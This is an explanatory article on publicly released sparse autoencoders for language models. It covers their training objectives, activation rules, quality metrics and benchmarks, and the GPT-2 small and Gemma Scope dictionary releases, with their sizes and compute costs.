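# Open releases of pretrained sparse autoencoders for language models

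## What a released sparse autoencoder is and how its quality is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute, train SAEs on language models because many of these directions match something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence. Training takes a lot of data and hardware, and a large model has dozens of layers to cover. Since 2024, a few organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team, have published the weights of their trained SAEs for anybody to download.

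### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model of the transformer type cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to several thousand. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are

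$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attn}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier sublayers have added, and each sublayer reads from it. The model's activations are the numbers computed at any of these points as it processes text.

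Most neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret, even though they seem like the natural units to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. GPT-4 produced short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites this figure alongside similar results from other attempts.

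One hypothesis about the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. This works because rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint interference. If large models do the same, the units to look for are directions, which outnumber the neurons.

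### Encoder, decoder and activation rule

An SAE looks for those directions. Take an activation vector $x$ of length $n$ and choose a number $M$, usually much larger than $n$. The SAE computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder produces $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is the strength of one latent, a learned unit whose direction is the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. The set of directions is called the dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the concept it may or may not represent.

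Training minimises a loss with two terms,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises having many latents active, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The pull is in opposite directions: with more active latents the reconstruction improves and becomes harder to read.

The activation rule $\sigma$ determines which latents are active. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' strengths. L1 is convenient for training, but it grows with the strength of each latent as well as with their number, so it pushes every active latent below its proper value. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced both with TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest latents, sets the rest to zero and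 needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta$, leaves values above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero. Its penalty is the number of active latents. This count changes in steps and has no slope for training to follow, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate one from the values in a narrow window around the threshold.

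A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1). The encoder uses the same directions and the biases are zero, so each latent's value before the rule applies is the dot product of its direction with $x$. If one token has only the second concept, at strength 5, its activation is (3, 4) and the dot products are 3, 5 and −4. If another token has the first concept at strength 5 and the third at strength 4, its activation is (5, −4) and the dot products are 5, −0.2 and 4.

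| Rule | Latents for (3, 4) | Reconstruction | Latents for (5, −4) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3, 5, 0 | (6, 4) | 5, 0, 4 | (5, −4) |
| ReLU, encoder bias −3 | 0, 2, 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2, 0, 1 | (2, −1) |
| TopK, K = 1 | 0, 5, 0 | (3, 4) | 5, 0, 0 | (5, 0) |
| JumpReLU, θ = 3.5 | 0, 5, 0 | (3, 4) | 5, 0, 4 | (5, −4) |

Plain ReLU turns on the first latent for a token that lacks the first concept, because the first two directions partly overlap. A negative bias removes this false activation but also shrinks all the others. TopK is exact on the first token but drops a concept from the second, because it must keep the same number of latents for every token. JumpReLU is correct on both tokens, but only because a threshold between 3 and 4 separates present concepts from absent ones in this example. In a real model, the values for present and absent concepts can overlap, and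 then no threshold fully separates them.

### Sites, widths and transcoders

An SAE's site is the place in a layer where the activations come from. Lieberum and colleagues used three sites per layer: the attention output (the combined outputs of the attention heads, before the sublayer's last linear step), the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP has added its part. An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its expansion factor is the width divided by the length of the activation vector. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has activations of length 2,304, so an SAE with 16,384 latents has an expansion factor of about 7.1. Bricken and colleagues tried factors from 1 to 256 on a one-layer model. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used 8 and 32.

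He and colleagues also trained a fourth object for each layer, the transcoder. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but instead of reconstructing the activations at one point in the model, it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The reconstruction term becomes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2$, so the transcoder learns to approximate the MLP's computation.

Transcoders make it easier to trace circuits, the chains of components behind a behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the direct contribution of an earlier transcoder latent to a later one on the same token. It is the earlier latent's strength multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the connection between their latents runs through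 all the MLP's neurons and changes with the input.

Studies disagree on whether transcoders match SAEs in quality. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE. Their transcoders also matched or beat SAEs on sparsity and faithfulness. But on Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders disturbed the model more than SAEs on the MLP output did at equal sparsity. They list possible reasons, including Gemma's different MLP design and errors in one implementation or the other. Later releases add skip transcoders, which have an extra linear path from input to output, and cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders, whose latents span several layers.

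### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

Releases usually report one number for sparsity, L0, and one or two for fidelity. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. In the worked example, L0 over the two tokens is 1 for TopK and 1.5 for JumpReLU.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared reconstruction error by the error of always guessing the average activation. The average of (3, 4) and (5, −4) is (4, 0), and guessing it every time gives a total squared error of 34. TopK's total error is 16, so its FVU is 16/34, or 0.47. The "explained variance" of He and colleagues instead compares the error with the squared length of the activation itself. Applied to the totals, this definition leaves 16/66, or 0.24, unexplained for the same TopK dictionary. Percentages from different releases are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

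Delta loss is the increase in the language model's next-token prediction loss when $\hat{x}$ replaces the real activation at the SAE's site. Lieberum and colleagues treat it as their main measure of fidelity. They found that residual-stream SAEs have consistently higher delta loss than SAEs for attention or MLP outputs, although FVU is roughly comparable. They attribute this to the fact that every later layer depends on the residual stream, whereas one sublayer's output is a small part of it and can be quite wrong without much effect on the model's predictions.

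An older variant, loss recovered, rescales the result so that a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale. Gao and colleagues report that their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

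A dead latent is one that has stopped firing, which wastes part of the SAE's width. The cutoff for counting a latent as dead is a matter of convention. Gao et al. used 10 million tokens without firing and found that up to 90% of latents died in runs without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures. He et al. used 100,000 tokens, a cutoff that also counts latents for very rare concepts as dead, and considered about 10% dead latents satisfactory.

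### Why no agreed measure exists

All these numbers measure how well the SAE copies activations, but researchers want to know whether its latents match the concepts the model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check the latents against. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reproduce every activation perfectly, by giving each its own latent, without explaining anything. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single guiding metric and found none that satisfied them, and a year later Lieberum and colleagues still saw no consensus.

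*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics instead of one. These test, among other things, whether a single latent can identify a known concept, whether a language model can predict from a written description where a latent will fire, and whether deleting a few latents removes one concept without affecting related ones. SAEs with better sparsity and fidelity did not reliably score better on the other metrics. The Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size inside one SAE, did slightly worse on the traditional trade-off between sparsity and fidelity but best on five of the eight metrics. One of those five measures feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its role.

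*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), by a co-author of the benchmark, audited six of the suite's tests and cast serious doubt on two of those five. Part of the audit used artificial activations with known features, built with the method from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Spurious correlation removal deletes the latents tied to a misleading cue and measures how far a biased classifier recovers. It ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation checks that deleting one class's latents harms only that class's classifier. At its standard setting, its scores had almost no correlation with the truth. With 500 latents deleted, both tests' scores fell as training went on, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one.

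The remaining tests did better, but they are poor at detecting small differences. Chanin trained four close variants of one design, three times each from different random starting points, and only seven of 34 scores separated the variants with any confidence. Four of the seven were plain reconstruction measures. The most reliable of the newer tests was a version of concept detection that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. Researchers still use the older measures partly because they have nothing steadier, and a small lead for one release on a single benchmark run is weak evidence that its latents are better.

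### What a user downloads

A released SAE is a file of numbers with a label giving the model, layer and site they apply to. For a JumpReLU SAE of width 16,384 on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the file holds the following.

| Part | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder matrix | 16,384 × 2,304 | 37,748,736 |
| Decoder matrix | 2,304 × 16,384 | 37,748,736 |
| Encoder bias | 16,384 | 16,384 |
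| Decoder bias | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Thresholds | 16,384 | 16,384 |

The two matrices contain nearly all of the SAE's weights, about 75.5 million. At 32 bits (four bytes) per weight, they take up 302 MB. Size is proportional to width, so an SAE with about a million latents for the same site takes up about 19 GB. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers halves these sizes, and Lieberum and colleagues saw negligible loss of quality when they ran both the SAE and the language model at that precision. They also folded the rescaling used in training into the published weights, so users can feed in raw activations. Users download the language model separately.

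A dictionary fits only the model it was trained on. Another model's vectors would need to have the same length, but the larger obstacle is that its directions can have different meanings. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix, and reversing this in the next set of weights, would change every direction in the space without changing the model's behavior. Two separately trained models therefore have no reason to represent a concept in the same direction, and neither do two distant layers of one model. The main exception is between closely related models. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) work nearly as well, by delta loss, on the version later trained to follow instructions, presumably because that training leaves most directions unchanged.

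Every model thus needs its own dictionaries, and a researcher who wants to follow a computation through the network needs them at every layer, often at several sites. According to Lieberum and colleagues, just storing the training activations for one site and layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 TiB, more than most university groups can manage. Researchers who use released dictionaries don't need to store these activations, and two groups that use the same file can check each other's claims about the same latent. In an early release, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, Marks and Mueller (2023) shared SAEs for the MLP outputs of Pythia-70m, a six-layer research model, to support reproducibility and save others the effort of training them.

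## The GPT-2 small dictionaries from OpenAI and Joseph Bloom

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 models, which OpenAI published in 2019. It has 12 layers, a residual stream of length 768 and about 124 million parameters, so it runs easily on one graphics card. Interpretability researchers had studied it heavily before SAEs became popular, and a few dictionaries for it existed by the end of 2023. One collection, jacobcd52's *gpt2-small-sparse-autoencoders* (2023), appeared on Hugging Face in November. OpenAI followed in December with *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*, whose dictionaries of 32,768 latents covered only the MLPs. Two larger releases followed in 2024. Joseph Bloom released dictionaries for the residual stream at every layer in February. In June, OpenAI released dictionaries that covered more sites at greater widths, along with a training recipe that others later copied.

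### Bloom's twelve residual-stream dictionaries

Bloom trained his set during the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, mentored by Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. His *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) presents 12 SAEs, one for the residual stream at the input to each layer. The layer 0 SAE therefore decomposes a token's starting vector, before any layer has acted on it, and no SAE covers the last layer's output.

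Each dictionary has 24,576 latents, an expansion factor of 32. Training each one used an L1 penalty and took about three hours on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. A week earlier, Bloom had trained a dictionary twice as wide on a billion tokens, which took 20 hours and cost perhaps $10 on an A6000 graphics card. At that hourly rate, training all twelve would cost less than $20. Bloom later uploaded the set as *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, where each dictionary is a 151 MB file under the permissive MIT licence.

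Bloom's figures for five of the layers are as follows.

| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Latents still alive | GPT-2's loss with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.2 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.8 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.7 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.1 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.2 | 100% | 3.57 |

GPT-2 small's loss on this text is about 3.3, so delta loss runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.27. L0 may rise with depth partly because Bloom used the same L1 coefficient for every layer, even though activation vectors get longer in later layers. Squared error grows with the square of the vectors' length, while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to length, so the penalty encourages sparsity less strongly in later layers.

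Readers of the post disagreed about how good these losses were. One pointed out that inserting a single SAE raised the loss by 0.3, roughly the gap between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Another replied that the comparison was loose because the Pythia figures come from different text and a different tokenizer. Bloom agreed that the scores were good only compared with earlier attempts.

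Another researcher tried to reproduce Bloom's table and got a loss of about 6 at layer 1, where Bloom had reported 3.33. The difference came from passage length. Bloom had trained and tested on 128 tokens at a time, and the two sets of measurements agreed at that length, but the reconstructions got much worse on longer passages. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so anyone who uses these dictionaries on a whole article is working outside the range that the published figures cover.

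Bloom had also credited ghost gradients, a technique that trains dead latents on the part of the activation that the rest of the dictionary fails to reconstruct, with keeping latents alive. Within a day of publication, a reader found a bug in the code, and Bloom's follow-up tests showed that the technique had not been working as intended. The later layers had few dead latents mainly because the dictionaries were narrower than before.

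Bloom then used the same method to train dictionaries on the input to layer 8 at eight widths, doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents. The download page, *Feature Splitting SAEs*, has the same MIT licence. The public training log, *Jbloom's workspace*, lists 300 million tokens for every run and times from just under two hours to just over seven. The widest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the narrowest but took only 3.6 times as long to train, presumably because running GPT-2 to produce the activations takes the same time at any width. All eight runs used one seed, which isolates the effect of width but leaves the effect of the random starting point unmeasured.

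In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask measured dictionaries of these eight widths at the same site. From the narrowest to the widest, the squared error fell by 58% while L0 rose only from 35 to 44. They used the range of widths to distinguish latents that add new information from latents that subdivide existing ones.

### OpenAI's sites and widths

The June 2024 release accompanied the paper by Gao and colleagues that introduced TopK SAEs for language models. The loading code in OpenAI's repository lists five sites in each layer: the MLP's hidden neurons, the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after each of the two sublayers. Bloom uploaded converted copies of the new dictionaries, including *GPT2-Small-OAI-v5-128k-resid-mid-SAEs* (2024), for every site except the hidden neurons, which OpenAI's December set had covered.

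OpenAI's dictionaries come in two widths. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists 131,072 latents for *0-ATT_128K-OAI* and 32,768 for *2-MLP_32K-OAI*, both trained on passages of 64 tokens. Their expansion factors are about 171 and 43, compared with 32 for Bloom's. The residual stream after one layer's MLP is also the input to the next layer, so OpenAI's and Bloom's sets overlap at eleven points in the network. At those points, a researcher can check whether a latent in one set has a counterpart in the other, which was trained by someone else with a different method.

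Gao and colleagues used a simple method to search a GPT-2 dictionary with 131,072 latents. They wrote a prompt, chose some next tokens to explain and others to contrast with them, and calculated which latents contributed most to the difference. They quickly found a latent for profanity. Holding it at a negative value made GPT-2's text much less profane, although the model still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt.

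### The auxiliary loss for dead latents

Wide dictionaries tend to have many dead latents. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, only 12 million of them alive. TopK does not solve this by itself. A latent that never ranks among the K largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and stays out of the top K.

Their remedy is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which resembles ghost gradients. The training code keeps track of which latents are dead. It takes the error that the live latents have left, $e = x - \hat{x}$, selects the dead latents with the highest values (typically 512 of them), and uses only those to build an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the error. The loss becomes

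$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2,$$

with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. Dead latents learn to describe what the live ones miss, until some of them are strong enough to enter the top K.

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, TopK with K = 1 turned the activation (5, −4) into (5, 0), leaving an error of (0, −4). Suppose the dictionary also has a dead latent with direction (−0.6, −0.8). Its dot product with the activation is 0.2, far too small for TopK to select it, so the ordinary loss doesn't train it. The auxiliary loss compares the latent's contribution, (−0.12, −0.16), with the error. Training can reduce the difference by turning the direction towards (0, −1) and making the latent respond more strongly. After enough steps, TopK will select the latent on tokens where the missing concept dominates.

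Gao and colleagues estimate the extra computation at about 10%. They also initialize each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so the latent initially responds to the same pattern it writes. In tests on a GPT-2 dictionary with two million latents, either measure alone made the number of dead latents fall during training after an early spike.

### One dictionary at several sparsity levels

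An ordinary TopK dictionary is poorly suited to users who want a short list of latents for reading and a longer one for accurate reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues trained with one K and then raised it at test time, reconstruction improved at values slightly above the original but got substantially worse at higher ones. Training had never used the values of latents outside the top K, so it had not made them accurate.

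Their solution, Multi-TopK, adds up the reconstruction error at more than one K:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = \mathcal{L}(K) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4K).$$

With K = 32, for instance, the dictionary has to reconstruct well from both its top 32 latents and its top 128. These two terms were enough for reconstruction to keep improving as the user admitted more latents, across the whole range tested, but they made it slightly worse at the original K.

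A Multi-TopK dictionary also works with a fixed threshold instead of a fixed count, with no loss of reconstruction quality. The number of active latents can then vary from token to token.

### The GPT-4 dictionary

The same paper describes a much larger dictionary, with 16 million latents, for GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens, over a hundred times as many as Bloom used for each of his dictionaries. The weights were too large for one processor, so the researchers split them 512 ways. They did not have enough computing power to train the dictionary until the error stopped falling.

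According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the company released the paper, the code, the full GPT-2 small suite, and a viewer for latents from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The viewer shows passages of text that activate a given GPT-4 latent, such as one for descriptions of people or things as flawed. OpenAI did not release the weights of the GPT-4 dictionary or of GPT-4 itself. Outsiders can therefore judge whether a latent's examples fit together, but they cannot run new text through the dictionary, steer the model with it, or remeasure its error.

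Readers have to rely on the paper's own figure for the fidelity of the GPT-4 dictionary. When the dictionary's reconstructions replace GPT-4's activations, the model performs about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. By this measure, the dictionary misses most of what GPT-4 gained from the last 90% of its compute, although it may still be useful for finding particular concepts.

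More latents would help, but Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed K, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and that error fell more slowly as the dictionaries widened. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents. Bloom's cost of a few dollars per dictionary therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of covering a large model equally well.

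### What GPT-2 small cannot show, and who still uses it

Many of the latents that Gao and colleagues highlighted in GPT-2 respond to the form of the text. One fires when an unexpected token breaks a repeating pattern. Another fires inside nested quotation marks and makes closing marks more likely. In GPT-4 they tended to find more complex latents, including some that respond to the same idea in several languages and some that respond to technical concepts such as algebraic rings. GPT-2 small is a base model that can do little multi-step reasoning, and researchers can learn almost nothing from its dictionaries about how a chat assistant follows instructions or refuses requests.

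GPT-2 small is more useful for testing methods. Gao and colleagues got qualitatively similar results in the experiments they ran on both GPT-2 small and the GPT-4 family, so it is reasonable to try a new activation rule or loss on the small model before paying for a larger run.

Direct use of the 2024 dictionaries in current research is hard to measure, and Hugging Face does not track downloads of *GPT2 Small SAEs*, Bloom's original upload. Use seems to have peaked in 2024. Of 19 later forum posts that link to Bloom's announcement, 18 date from that year and one from February 2025. The documentation of SAELens, a software library for SAEs, once used Bloom's set as its loading example, but newer documentation uses Google's Gemma Scope. Forum links and code examples are only a rough proxy for use in papers, but they suggest that people now use the dictionaries mainly for teaching, quick tests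 and comparison with older results.

GPT-2 small is still in use. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page still hosts both sets, and in November 2026 it added ICA Lens, by Sida Liu, Feijiang Han and colleagues, and a new collection of MLP neurons. Researchers have also applied OpenAI's training recipe to other models. The *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, for example, uses TopK and the AuxK loss on all 30 layers of another small model and reports no dead latents in any layer.

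## Gemma Scope for Gemma 2

On 31 July 2024, Lieberum and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope, a suite of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 is a family of open models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Most earlier SAE work on modern models had covered the residual stream at a single layer. To support circuit analysis, the team trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of the two smaller models.

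### Coverage by model, site and width

In the table, K stands for 1,024 latents and M for 1,048,576. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base (26 layers) | 16K | all layers | all layers | all layers | 4 billion |
| | 64K | all layers | all layers | all layers | 8 billion |
| | 32K, 128K, 256K, 512K | none | none | layer 12 | 8 billion |
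| | 1M | none | none | layers 5, 12, 19 | 16 billion |
| 9B base (42 layers) | 16K | all layers | all layers | all layers | 4 billion |
| | 128K | all layers | all layers | all layers | 8 billion |
| | 32K, 64K, 256K, 512K | none | none | layer 20 | 8 billion |
| | 1M | none | none | layers 9, 20, 31 | 16 billion |
| 27B base (46 layers) | 128K | none | none | layers 10, 22, 34 | 8 billion |
| 9B instruction-tuned (42 layers) | 16K | none | none | layers 9, 20, 31 | 4 billion |
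| | 128K | none | none | layers 9, 20, 31 | 8 billion |

The two smaller base models have two widths at every site and layer, which gives

$$26 \times 3 \times 2 + 42 \times 3 \times 2 = 156 + 252 = 408 \text{ dictionaries.}$$

The other rows list 23 more dictionaries, all on the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues also trained a transcoder for each of the 26 MLPs in the 2B model.

Only the 16K dictionaries allow a comparison of the 2B and 9B models at every layer and at equal width, because the other width available at every layer is 64K for the 2B model and 128K for the 9B model. Even the 16K dictionaries have different expansion factors on the residual stream, about 7.1 for the 2B model and 4.6 for the 9B model, because the 9B model's vectors are longer. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives vector lengths of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 for the 2B, 9B and 27B models. The attention vectors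 have a different length because Lieberum and colleagues concatenated the outputs of all the heads. In the 9B model, 16 heads of size 256 make a vector of 4,096 numbers.

At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the dictionary widths run from 16K to 512K, doubling at each step, with the same sparsity penalties at each width. This lets researchers study the effect of width on its own, and the wider dictionaries reconstruct better at equal sparsity. The 1M dictionaries were trained with different penalties, so they aren't part of this series.

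Lieberum and colleagues trained the six dictionaries for the instruction-tuned model on the same documents they had used for the base models, not on real conversations. They added to these documents the markers that Gemma's chat format puts before a user's message and before the model's reply. They excluded the opening marker from training because its activations are much larger than the rest and identical in every document.

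### Several sparsity levels for each dictionary

The total exceeds 2,000 because Lieberum and colleagues trained most dictionaries several times with different sparsity penalties. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* has six versions of the 256K dictionary at layer 12 of the 2B model, with L0 values of 11, 21, 36, 67, 121 and 243. Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* also has six versions of the 128K dictionary at layer 36 of the 9B model, with L0 values from 10 to 180.

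Separate training lets each version specialise, which a single Multi-TopK dictionary cannot do, but latent 500 may not have the same meaning in different versions. Anyone reporting a finding about a Gemma Scope latent therefore has to give the SAE's L0 as well as its layer, site and width.

Since releasing the collection, Google has added experimental dictionaries for the 2B model's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. It has also removed some 9B dictionaries trained with a nonstandard learning rate.

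### The stated cost

Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope required more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk and produced more than 30 million latents.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) puts GPT-3's training compute at $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, a fifth of which is about $6.3 \times 10^{22}$. In the release announcement, Lieberum and colleagues instead compared Gemma Scope's compute to that of Gemma 2 9B, putting it at about 15% of the compute used to train that model. This excludes the compute used by the larger model whose predictions served as training targets. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, and Gemma 2 9B has 9.2 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. Fifteen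 percent of the product is about $6.7 \times 10^{22}$, so the two comparisons agree.

The latent count includes each combination of model, site, layer and width only once. The 408 dictionaries hold 25 million latents, and the six 1M dictionaries add 6.3 million. Counting every sparsity level would make the total several times larger. Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of the latents probably overlap, so the suite has far fewer than 30 million distinct concepts.

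The Gemma Scope paper does not report the project's monetary cost, energy use or staff time. It also does not break down the compute into running Gemma 2, training the published dictionaries and testing settings. The cost of storing the 20 PiB of data is hard to estimate because it depends on how long the data stays on disk, and the paper does not give a total duration.

### The cost of one dictionary

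A single dictionary gives a clearer idea of the scale. Take a 128K dictionary for the residual stream of the 9B model. Training uses 8 billion tokens, each with an activation vector of 3,584 numbers, and each number takes four bytes:

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes} \approx 104 \text{ TiB.}$$

Lieberum and colleagues round this to 100 TiB and put the total for all sites and layers of the two smaller models at about 17 PiB. The rest of the 20 PiB is for the longer training runs, the 27B model and spare tokens.

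Each training step processes 4,096 tokens and takes 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. The training time is therefore

$$\frac{8 \times 10^9}{4{,}096} \times 0.045 \text{ s} \approx 88{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 24 \text{ hours,}$$

or about 195 chip-hours. A reader could multiply this by a rental price, but the result would cover one successful run and omit the cost of producing the activations, storing them and choosing the settings.

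The dictionary has about 940 million weights. At six operations per weight per token, training it takes $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about 660 times as many as one of Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries. The whole Gemma Scope compute budget would be enough for about 1,400 runs of this size. Most of the published dictionaries are smaller, but a few are much larger. A 1M dictionary at the same site has eight times the latents and trains on twice the tokens, so it takes 16 times as many operations. It has 7.5 billion weights, close to the 9.2 billion in the model it decomposes.

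### Why the team stored activations

A team training SAEs can either run the language model during training and discard the activations after use, or run it once and save them. Regenerating GPT-2 small's activations on OpenWebText takes little compute. But Gemma 2 9B is much larger, and running it takes more compute than training the SAE.

Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or about 17 billion per token for Gemma 2 9B without its embeddings. Computing activations at layer 20 requires only half of the model, but this is still about 1.5 times the 5.6 billion operations per token needed to train the 128K dictionary. If six runs with different sparsity penalties each regenerated their activations, Google would have to repeat that computation six times.

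Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storage also let them retrain any dictionary at any time and vary the sparsity penalty separately from other settings. They acknowledge that regenerating can be better for a team with little disk space or slow disks, or for one that knows all its settings in advance and could run the model once to train every dictionary at the same time.

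### How one data stream fed many runs

Training on saved activations creates a different bottleneck, disk read speed. Training the 128K dictionary requires 4,096 vectors of 3,584 four-byte numbers every 45 milliseconds, or 1.3 gigabytes per second. Several runs at the same site would each need this much bandwidth if they read the disk separately.

Lieberum and colleagues therefore put shared servers between the disks and the training runs. Each site and layer had several servers, each of which read its own portion of the data and kept a set of batches in memory. All the runs for that site and layer requested batches from these servers, so one read from disk could supply many dictionaries. The servers replaced their oldest batches with new ones as requests came in.

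Some runs were slower because of their width or because they crashed. Each run logged the batches it had processed, and a server could reread the data to supply any that a slow run had missed. As a result, dictionaries at the same site did not always train on the same data or in the same order. Lieberum and colleagues thought the extra speed was worth this, but it means that two versions can differ slightly for reasons other than their width or sparsity penalty.

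Before training, the team shuffled the activations in groups of about a million, so that a batch would not consist of neighbouring tokens from a few documents. They suspected that a complete shuffle would make little difference but did not test this systematically.

Lieberum and colleagues also divided the activations at each site by a constant so that their average squared length was 1. Raw activations can differ in length by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. After this scaling, they could use one learning rate and one JumpReLU window width for the whole suite, and sparsity coefficients transferred more reliably between sites.

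### Why wide dictionaries needed splitting

Eight chips can share the training of one dictionary in two ways. In data parallelism, each chip holds a full copy of the dictionary and processes an eighth of the batch. The chips then combine their gradients, the adjustments that training makes to each weight. For the 128K dictionary, they exchange about 940 million numbers at every step.

In tensor parallelism, each chip holds an eighth of the latents and processes the whole batch. Each chip computes a partial reconstruction from its own 16,384 latents, and the chips add these together. The sum has 4,096 × 3,584 (14.7 million) entries, 64 times fewer than the gradients. Lieberum and colleagues used this method for every width above 16K, and the 128K run ran at about half of the chips' theoretical maximum speed.

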